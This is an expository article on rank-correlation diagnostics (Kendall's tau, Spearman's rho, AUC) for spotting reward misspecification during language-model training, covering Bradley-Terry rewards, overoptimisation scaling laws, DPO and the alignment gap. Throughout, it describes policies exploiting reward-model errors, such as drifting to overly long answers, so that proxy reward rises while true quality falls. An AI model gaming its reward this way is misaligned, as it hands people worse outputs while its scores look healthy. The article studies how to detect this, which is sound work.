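# Rank correlation diagnostics for detecting reward misspecification during training

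## What can rankings reveal about a faulty reward?

Rank correlation diagnostics measure how closely two orderings of the same items agree. In language model training, the items are responses to a prompt. They can be ordered by the probability the model gives them, by the numerical score (the reward) that training tries to raise, or by the human judgments that the reward stands in for. A reward is misspecified when it differs from those judgments in ways that can teach the model the wrong behavior. Researchers would like to catch this early, while the model's answers still look fine, and a change in how well the orderings agree is one sign they can look for.

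### How reward training works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and so assigns a probability to every possible response. When researchers treat the model being trained as a probability distribution over responses, they call it the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts that distribution towards responses that people like.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used an early version of this method to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. They started with a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. They sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the model being trained (the policy), and paid labellers to pick the better of two. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. Given a prompt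 x and a response y, it returns a single number, r(x, y). The policy then generated new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

The step from choices to numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

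Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The resulting score is the proxy reward. The judgments it approximates are the gold preferences, and a score that captured them perfectly would be the gold reward.

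The policy does not chase the proxy reward alone. Its objective is the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy, meaning the model as it was before reward training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model learned its scores.

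Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and needs no further training of the policy. One draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger N selects more strongly for high proxy reward.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model learns from a limited number of human choices, so it makes errors, and a policy trained to maximise its score, the proxy reward, may exploit them. At first, responses improve as the proxy reward rises. Past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called over-optimisation.

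Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the effect with people would have taken a great many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and the researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure the gold reward at every stage. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the gold model is larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and a small proxy is similarly unable to fully capture a large gold model.

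The gold reward rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the penalty above. In the best-of-N curve, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. That curve was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward declined less. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the start, though the paper warns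 that this result may depend on its settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit. It then ranks ordinary answers correctly but misranks very long ones, which the policy has started to write. The gold reward falls only if the order of the responses changes in this way. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for lucky noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. With equal variance in the noise and the gold reward, each extra proxy point would bring half a gold point on average.

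Stiennon and colleagues had already seen such a reversal with human judges. When they optimised far enough against the reward model, its scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

The synthetic experiment is also limited, because its gold model is another reward model, which may share blind spots with the proxies and cannot represent the difference between what labellers choose and what people really want. Still, the basic pattern has held up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the setup with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the gold reward one can gain before the peak grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they covered, multiplies the square-root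 term by only 1.4. They also cite evidence of the same rise and fall in methods that fit the policy directly to preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from optimising a proxy instead of the gold reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward error, and also as the KL penalty weakens. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the pattern in practice. Runs look healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while evaluations of the finished model peak and then decline. The average proxy reward is therefore a poor warning sign, because it rises in both good and bad runs.

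### Why compare orderings

Raw reward scores are awkward to compare because only the difference between two scores matters in the Bradley-Terry formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, conclude that one should either fix the scale by convention or interpret a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it produces. Stiennon and colleagues fixed theirs by setting the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so the data also do not determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another, which matters when one pools responses across prompts.

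The unit of a reward score is also unreliable. In theory, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one response wins. But Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold-model score as the winner, however small the gap. This left the proxies miscalibrated, so they had to rescale the scores afterwards.

Likelihoods and rewards are measured in different units. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, which is so small that researchers usually work with its logarithm. A response might have a log-likelihood of −41 and a reward of 2.1, and the difference between those numbers would be meaningless. Rank statistics avoid this problem. Kendall's tau, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes in *Kendall tau metric*, stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of either variable, so ranking responses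 by likelihood or by log-likelihood gives the same result.

Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons from people rather than ratings on a fixed scale, and cited other research in support of that choice. Ranking k responses is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since it yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

### Tau, rho and pairwise accuracy

Suppose people rank four responses to one prompt A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The reward model gives A a score of 2.1, C 0.9, B 0.4 and D −1.3, so its order is A, C, B, D.

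Four responses make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. A pair is concordant if both orderings put the same response first, and discordant otherwise. Here only BC is discordant. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the gold preferences, which here is 5/6, or 83%.

Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Tau runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical orderings, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives its expected value as zero for independent variables. When there are no ties and both statistics use the same pairs, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two carry the same information on different scales. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50% but a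 tau of about zero, so the same reward model can sound better by its accuracy of 83% than by its tau of 0.67.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks in place of raw values. Without ties it reduces to

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n the number of responses. B and C are each one place out, so Σd² = 2 and rho = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

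Rho squares the displacements, so it is more sensitive than tau to a response ranked far from its correct place. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, a reward model that ranks the responses B, A, D, C and one that ranks them B, C, A, D each get two pairs wrong, so tau is 0.33 for both. But the second model ranks the best response third, and its rho is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the first.

Reward scores can be correlated with any property that might be misleading the reward model, not just with human preferences, and this sometimes exposes a fault that accuracy misses. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model that agreed with human choices on 70.1% of pairs and whose scores had a tau of 0.422 with response length. In a version trained to keep length out of the score, tau fell to 0.008 and accuracy to 69.2%. Some correlation with length was to be expected, because people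 had preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, but the second model was nearly as accurate without it.

### Three comparisons

Likelihoods, proxy rewards and gold preferences give three possible pairings.

| Comparison | Gold labels needed? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-reward agreement | No | Does the policy give higher likelihood to responses with higher proxy reward? |
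| Reward-gold agreement | Yes | Does the proxy reward order responses as people would? |
| Policy-gold agreement | Yes | Does the policy give higher likelihood to the responses people prefer? |

Reward-gold agreement tests for misspecification directly, but it is expensive because it requires new labels during training. Labels collected beforehand will not show a fault in responses that the policy has only begun to produce. Human judges also disagree. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so no reward model could match every judge on every pair.

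Policy-gold agreement is closest to what one finally cares about, but a low value does not locate the fault. The reward may be wrong, or the reward may be right and the policy may not have learned it. (Some researchers rank by the change in likelihood since the start of training, the implicit reward, in place of the likelihood itself.)

Policy-reward agreement is the easiest of the three to compute, because the policy's likelihood and the reward model's score are available for any sampled response, at any point in training, without human involvement. This makes it attractive as an early warning, but it is also the hardest of the three to interpret. In the example, if the policy's likelihoods give the order C, A, B, D, its tau is 0.67 with the reward model and 0.33 with the gold order. If they instead give A, B, C, D, the tau with the reward model is still 0.67, but the policy matches the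 gold order perfectly. The policy-reward tau therefore doesn't show whether the policy has added an error of its own or avoided the reward model's error.

Knowing reward-gold agreement as well narrows things down only somewhat. If the policy and the gold preferences order a pair differently, the reward model must disagree with one of them on that pair. It follows that, without ties,

tau(policy, gold) ≥ tau(policy, reward) + tau(reward, gold) − 1

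When three rankings are compared in pairs using Kendall's tau, two correlations of 0.8 mean the third is at least 0.6, while two of 0.5 mean only that the third is not negative. A policy that copies a faulty reward model's ranking exactly has a policy-reward tau of 1, even though it reproduces all of the reward model's mistakes.

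## How are the statistics computed, and how noisy are they?

Kendall's tau from a single set of four responses is very weak evidence, though so few responses are easy to rank by hand. If a reward model put them in random order, its tau with the gold order would still be 0.67 or higher one time in six, so a usable measurement needs many prompts. The result also depends on which pairs are compared and how ties are treated, and two papers that both report Kendall's tau may differ on both.

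### From responses to an average

A typical procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of prompts and sample N responses to each from the policy as it stands at that point in training.
2. Score every response: its log-likelihood under the policy, its proxy reward and, if one can afford the labels, its gold reward.
3. For each prompt, rank the responses by each score, go through all N(N − 1)/2 pairs and compute tau.
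4. Average the taus over the prompts.
5. Estimate the error by bootstrapping. Draw a new set of prompts from the old one with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same with the responses to each prompt, then repeat steps 3 and 4. After about 1,000 rounds, the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages is a 95% confidence interval.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, resampled both prompts and responses when they measured how well a proxy reward agreed with a stronger model's grades. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, resampled only whole prompts. Both methods keep responses to the same prompt together. Resampling individual pairs as if they were independent would make the confidence interval too narrow, because each of a prompt's N responses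 appears in N − 1 pairs. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, but when the rankings are unrelated, those pairs give an estimate of tau only about as precise as 29 independent pairs would.

Resampling responses can draw the same response twice, and the two copies form a pair that is neither concordant nor discordant. With N responses, on average one pair in N is of this kind, so a tau that divides by all pairs comes out a quarter too small when there are four responses. Leaving such pairs out of the count corrects this.

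### Tau, accuracy and the choice of pairs

With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties, tau is (C − D)/(C + D), which equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. If there are no ties and a reward model's tau and accuracy do not fit this formula, they must have been computed on different pairs or averaged differently.

Averaging alone can make a large difference. Suppose a reward model orders 72 of 120 pairs correctly for a prompt with 16 responses, and all six pairs for a prompt with four. The two taus are 0.2 and 1, with an average of 0.6. Counting all 126 within-prompt pairs together gives an accuracy of 62% and a tau of only 0.24, because the first prompt supplies nearly all the pairs. Neither figure is wrong, but averaging by prompt gives each prompt the same weight. (Both count a mistake among the worst responses as heavily as one at the top, unlike the top-weighted measures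 discussed later.)

The statistics also depend on which responses are compared. Landesberg's data included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. A language model acting as judge ordered 67.6% of untied pairs correctly when all the responses came from similar, well-behaved models. Adding pairs with the unhelpful response raised this to 88.2%, although the judge was no better at the hard comparisons.

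Some papers compute pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau on different pairs. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that scores camera images of a robot by its progress on a task. Their accuracy includes pairs of images from different recordings, while their tau uses only pairs from the same recording. According to the text, tau considers only consecutive images, which have similar rewards and are hard to order, but the printed formula sums over all pairs in the recording. On a task held out of training, the accuracy was 0.51 and tau was 0.47. If both were computed on the same pairs without ties, an accuracy of 0.51 would give a tau of 0.02.

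Gold labels may also cover only some of the pairs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) computes tau only on the pairs that a person has ranked. If someone has compared two of the three possible pairs, and the reward agrees with one judgment and disagrees with the other, tau is zero. This method requires fewer labels, but tau then describes only the pairs that someone chose to label.

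### Sampling error

When two rankings are unrelated and have no ties, the variance of tau for N responses is

2(2N + 5) / [9N(N − 1)]

The square root of the variance gives the standard deviation for one prompt. Dividing this by the square root of the number of prompts gives the standard error of the mean.

| Responses per prompt | Pairs | Standard deviation, one prompt | Standard error, mean of 1,000 prompts |
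|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.29 | 0.009 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.19 | 0.006 |

A tau from one prompt therefore gives little information even with 16 responses, while a mean over 1,000 prompts is precise even with four. This makes it hard to identify individual prompts on which the reward has gone wrong. With four responses per prompt, an unrelated ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of being a perfect reversal, so a list of the prompts with the lowest tau will contain many false alarms.

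For a fixed total number of responses, the formula gives the mean a lower variance when each prompt has more responses. Going from four to 16 responses per prompt cuts that variance by about 43%, even though it leaves only a quarter as many prompts. But the formula doesn't account for real differences between prompts. If a reward model ranks well on coding questions and badly on medical ones, estimating its average performance accurately requires more prompts, not more responses to each.

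The bootstrap captures both sources of error. Landesberg's judge had a mean tau of 0.26 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.28) over 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The formula would give a half-width of 0.014 instead of 0.02. The wider interval probably reflects the judge's many tied scores and real differences between prompts. Ye and Benton used the Pearson correlation and found they needed about 1,000 responses in total for a clean measurement. They worked with sets such as 50 prompts with 16 responses each.

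That is enough to establish that two rankings agree, but not to detect a small change. By the formula, 50 prompts with 16 responses each give a standard error of 0.026. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error of 0.037 if they are independent, so a fall in tau from 0.40 to 0.35 could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts and eight responses each, the standard error of the difference is 0.013, and the same fall would be unlikely to be chance. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint (saved version of the policy) also reduces the error, because differences between prompts then largely cancel.

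### Why pooling misleads

The correlation can be computed separately for each prompt or across all the responses in a single list. Suppose prompt A has two responses with proxy scores of 1 and 2 and gold scores of 2 and 1, and prompt B has two with proxy scores of 11 and 12 and gold scores of 12 and 11. The proxy ranks both pairs in the wrong order, so tau is −1 within each prompt.

Pooling the four responses gives six pairs. The two within-prompt pairs are discordant, but the four pairs between a response to A and a response to B are all concordant, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Spearman's rho is 0.6, and the Pearson correlation is 0.98. With 100 prompts of this kind, each at its own level, the proxy would still choose the worse response every time, but the pooled tau would be 0.99 because only 100 of the 19,900 pairs lie within a prompt.

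Comparisons between prompts are irrelevant to best-of-N, which chooses among responses to one prompt, and they matter little to many training methods. Ye and Benton used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and uses each response's advantage, meaning how far its reward is above or below the group average. They show that if an update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the change in gold reward depends on the average product of the proxy and gold advantages. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of these advantages, but it can greatly change a correlation pooled across prompts.

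Landesberg measured the size of the problem by having GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The Pearson correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 when pooled across prompts but 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These figures imply that within-prompt agreement contributed only about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47, and the rest came from agreement about which prompts had better responses overall. In a smaller test with five judges, the pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. The best judge had 0.87 pooled and 0.70 within prompts, and the worst had 0.31 and 0.23.

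Machine translation researchers have a control for this, called "sentinel" metrics. One of them, described in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), scores translations from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it cannot rank them, but it could still show a pooled correlation if its scores track how hard passages are to translate. Earlier work with such metrics, cited in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), found that pooling may make comparisons between metrics unfair.

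Landesberg notes that pooling can still suit a comparison of whole models across many prompts, where the average level matters. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for judging whether a reward will push a policy in the right direction.

### Ties and pass/fail rewards

Language models asked for a grade often give two responses the same score, whereas reward models that output a real number seldom do. Landesberg's judge could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it tied on 66.5% of pairs. It was right on 67.6% of the pairs where neither the judge nor the labels tied, but counting each unresolved tie as a coin toss lowered its accuracy to 55.2%. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that human experts' ratings also tied on 42% to 53% of pairs of translations, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

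The usual correction is tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)]

T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and T₂ is the number tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both are excluded. The original tau instead divides by all pairs, so it gives two identical rankings a value below 1 if they contain ties.

Tau-b gives a metric no credit for correctly predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A metric that scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another metric scores them 0 to 5 in order, so it ranks six pairs that people tied. The two metrics have almost the same tau-b, 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues therefore prefer an accuracy that counts correctly predicted ties as successes, which gives 93% and 60%. To avoid penalising metrics that rarely produce ties,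 they also treat small score differences as ties, and choose the cut-off that gives the best agreement. For reward models, the choice between tau-b and this accuracy depends on whether ranking responses that people consider equal does harm. If people are indifferent between a short answer and a long one but the reward model always scores the long one higher, training will still push towards longer answers.

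When every response to a prompt has the same score, tau-b is undefined, and researchers usually leave that prompt out of the average. This can inflate the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse bins, its average tau-b rose sharply because the hardest groups became all ties and dropped out of the average. An average tau-b is therefore hard to interpret without the number of prompts it includes.

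Many pairs of responses tie when the reward is pass or fail, as it is for mathematics problems with a known answer. If k of N responses pass, only k(N − k) pairs differ in reward. A policy's likelihoods rarely tie, so tau-b between likelihood and reward cannot reach 1. With eight responses, its maximum is 0.76 when four pass but only 0.50 when seven pass. As the policy improves and more responses pass, tau-b can fall even though likelihood still separates passes from failures perfectly.

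The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem. The ROC curve shows, for every possible cut-off score, what share of the passes and what share of the failures lie above it. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen pass outscores a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. It is therefore pairwise accuracy on the pairs that have an order, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation at any pass rate. When only the pass/fail scores contain ties,

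tau-b = (2 × AUC − 1) × √[2k(N − k) / (N(N − 1))]

The square root is the ceiling that moves with the pass rate.

AUC is also undefined when all responses to a prompt pass or all fail, but such prompts matter less here. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that every advantage in such a group is zero under GRPO, so the policy learns nothing from it.

The choice of pairs affects AUC as much as it affects tau. Zhang and colleagues built a model that predicts how likely a policy is to solve a prompt. Their AUC compares different prompts at one checkpoint, while their pairwise accuracy compares the same prompt across checkpoints. In one test, a conventional predictor updated continually had an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.68, while one retrained from scratch at each step had an AUC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.88. Which predictor looks better therefore depends on the pairs. Neither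 their AUC nor their accuracy measures how well a score ranks several responses to one prompt.

### Noisy labels

Errors in the gold labels pull tau towards zero. If each label has a chance e of pointing the wrong way, regardless of what the reward model predicts, the expected result is

measured tau = (1 − 2e) × true tau

Researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each judge errs independently and equally often, this implies an error rate of 16%, which reduces the measured tau to about 0.68 times its true value. Even a perfect reward model would then have a measured tau of about 0.68, and one with a true tau of 0.6 would appear to have 0.41. These are rough estimates, because some disagreement reflects real differences in taste.

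In practice, errors are concentrated in close comparisons. Ye and Benton used Claude Opus 4.1 as their expert, and when it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If the noise is normally distributed, the expert will put two stories that deserve grades five points apart in the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging four grades for each story would reduce this to about one in 17. Noise in the proxy's grades also causes ordering errors, and Ye and Benton found that averaging several proxy grades per response raised the proxy's agreement with the expert.

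Training can make a policy's responses more alike, so that more of the comparisons are close. Tau may then fall even if neither the reward model nor the judges have changed. Regrading some of the responses at each checkpoint helps to detect this. If the original and repeat gold labels agree less than they did at earlier checkpoints, at least part of the fall in tau comes from the labels.

### The effect of response length

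Ranking texts by log-likelihood tends to favor shorter ones. A log-likelihood is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so each extra token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this effect in text classification, where a model heavily over-predicted short category names such as "Sports".

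A 20-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a log-likelihood of −13.9, and a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a log-likelihood of −22.3. The short response therefore ranks higher, although the model assigned a higher probability to each token of the long one. Dividing by length gives −0.69 and −0.22, which reverses the order.

Dividing by length does not remove the distortion and may replace a bias towards short responses with one towards long responses. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average log-probability rises steadily over the course of a response, as the earlier text makes the continuation easier to predict. Longer responses therefore tend to have a higher average. *LBR* (2026) reports a similar over-correction in language models that recommend products, where longer item names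 contain more tokens that are easy to predict. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), which uses likelihood as a measure of confidence, also warns that normalising by length can introduce a new bias.

The distortion is a particular problem for policy-reward agreement, because rewards often depend on length too. The standard reward model in *ODIN*, whose scores rose with length, was right on 86.8% of pairs when people preferred the longer response but only 39.3% when they preferred the shorter one. If such a model scores the 100-token response in the example higher, that pair is discordant under total log-likelihood but concordant under the per-token average. Over many pairs, the sign of tau could depend on this choice alone.

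One precaution is to compute tau both ways and check whether the conclusion holds. Another is to compare only responses of similar length, though this discards pairs. Ranking by implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-likelihood, which removes the part of the length effect that the two models share.

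## Should a well-trained policy rank responses as its reward does?

Subtracting the reference policy's log-likelihood reduces the effect of length. It also makes the best possible policy's ranking of responses match the reward's when training maximises a reward minus a KL penalty. Without the subtraction, that policy's likelihoods can rank responses differently, or even in exactly the opposite order, although nothing is wrong with the reward or the training.

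### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the best policy is the set of probabilities π(y) that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

while adding up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(y) and set the result to zero:

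r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. For each prompt x, then,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses. No other policy does as well. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero only when the two policies are identical. The formula is older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

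Training thus multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so at the optimum the implicit reward orders those responses exactly as the reward does, whatever the value of β. The second term varies between prompts, so a correlation pooled across prompts could be imperfect even at the optimum.

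The optimal policy's raw likelihoods need not rank responses as the reward does. Its log-likelihood gap between two responses equals the reference policy's gap plus the reward gap divided by β. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the higher-reward response therefore remains less likely whenever the reference policy's log-likelihood gap in favor of the other response is larger than the reward gap divided by β.

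Suppose a prompt has four possible responses with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the reference policy gives the worst one the highest probability.

| Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 2 | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.146 | 0.307 | −1.23 | −0.97 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.238 | 0.304 | −0.23 | 0.03 |
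| 2 | 0.15 | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.293 | 0.138 | 1.77 | 2.03 |

Before training, the tau between likelihood and reward is −1. After perfect optimisation, it is 0.67 at β = 1, where only the top two responses are in the wrong order, and still −1 at β = 2. The tau between implicit reward and reward is 1 at both values of β.

The policy trained at β = 2 has still improved, with its average reward rising from 0.75 to 1.22. A smaller β would flip the remaining misordered pairs one at a time, and tau would reach 1 once β fell below 0.91. Raw likelihood and reward can therefore agree poorly even when the reward is sound, because the reference policy ranked the responses differently and the penalty kept the trained policy close to it.

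Researchers often set β far below 1, but real responses have far larger gaps in log-likelihood than these four. In the earlier example of response length, the 20-token response had a log-likelihood 8.4 higher than the 100-token one. At β = 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward shifts the gap by 10, enough to reverse that order. If the longer response had 300 tokens, each as probable as before, the gap would be 53, and reversing it would take more than five points of reward.

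### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the formula for the optimum into a training method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, substituted the rearranged formula into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, this leaves

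P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

DPO adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded human choices under this formula. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the recorded choice's probability. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

Each update raises the likelihood of y_w and lowers that of y_l, in proportion to the weight σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight shrinks as the implicit reward comes to favor y_w, even if y_l still has the higher likelihood.

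DPO therefore targets the order of the implicit rewards. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study contextual preference accuracy, the share of pairs that the implicit reward orders as people do. They prove that this accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss) below the best achievable value, where excess loss is measured from the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. The guarantee is loose, because an excess loss of 0.02 still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points.

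Wills and colleagues also identify an error that a larger model cannot remove. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that they choose A over C 88% of the time. If the true figure is also 73%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. The best fit still ranks the responses correctly, but its probabilities are wrong. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, however, every ranking gets at least one pair wrong. Ordinary reward models have the same limitation because they also give each response a single score.

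### The alignment gap

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested the common belief that preference training makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which π(y_w | x) ≥ π(y_l | x), and used it to study how training works rather than to judge model quality.

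A perfect score isn't always attainable, so they derived the score that perfect training would give. If a share α of raters prefers y_w, the Bradley-Terry model puts the reward gap at log [α/(1 − α)]. The optimal policy then satisfies

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right-hand side is greater than 1. When three quarters of raters prefer y_w and β = 1, the optimal policy ranks y_w above y_l as long as the reference policy favored y_l by less than 3 to 1. At β = 0.1, that threshold rises to about 59,000 to 1.

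Chen and colleagues applied the formula to four openly available models of the time, using a validation set from AlpacaFarm in which several people had judged each pair. They did not know β for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median of the five results, with the range in brackets.

| Model | Length-normalised accuracy | Idealised | Raw accuracy | Idealised |
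|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% (86–100%) | 42% | 99% (90–100%) |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 42% | 99% (91–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% (73–97%) | 40% | 93% (67–100%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% (87–100%) | 40% | 99% (91–100%) |

They called the shortfall the alignment gap. It ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points when measured from the medians. Total likelihood is biased against long responses, which probably explains part of the low raw scores.

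DPO barely changed raw ranking accuracy on the same data. Tulu 2 went from 41.9% to 42.1%, and Zephyr from 41.5% to 42.1%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 40.2%, the same as Llama 2 Chat. Ranking accuracy was evidently a poor guide to how well a model answered. It also depended heavily on the data. On a set of synthetic comparisons, Llama 2 had a length-normalised accuracy of 93.6% before any preference training.

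The idealised figures are probably too high. They assume a perfect fit to the test pairs, which these models may never have seen in training. Where the raters were unanimous, Chen and colleagues also assumed that only 0.1% of people would prefer the rejected response. Yet if 85% of people preferred a response, four raters would all choose it about half the time. The log-odds would then be 1.7, not 6.9, so training would push only a quarter as hard as assumed to reverse the reference policy's ranking. The exact size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but this could hardly explain why DPO barely changed accuracy.

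### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking

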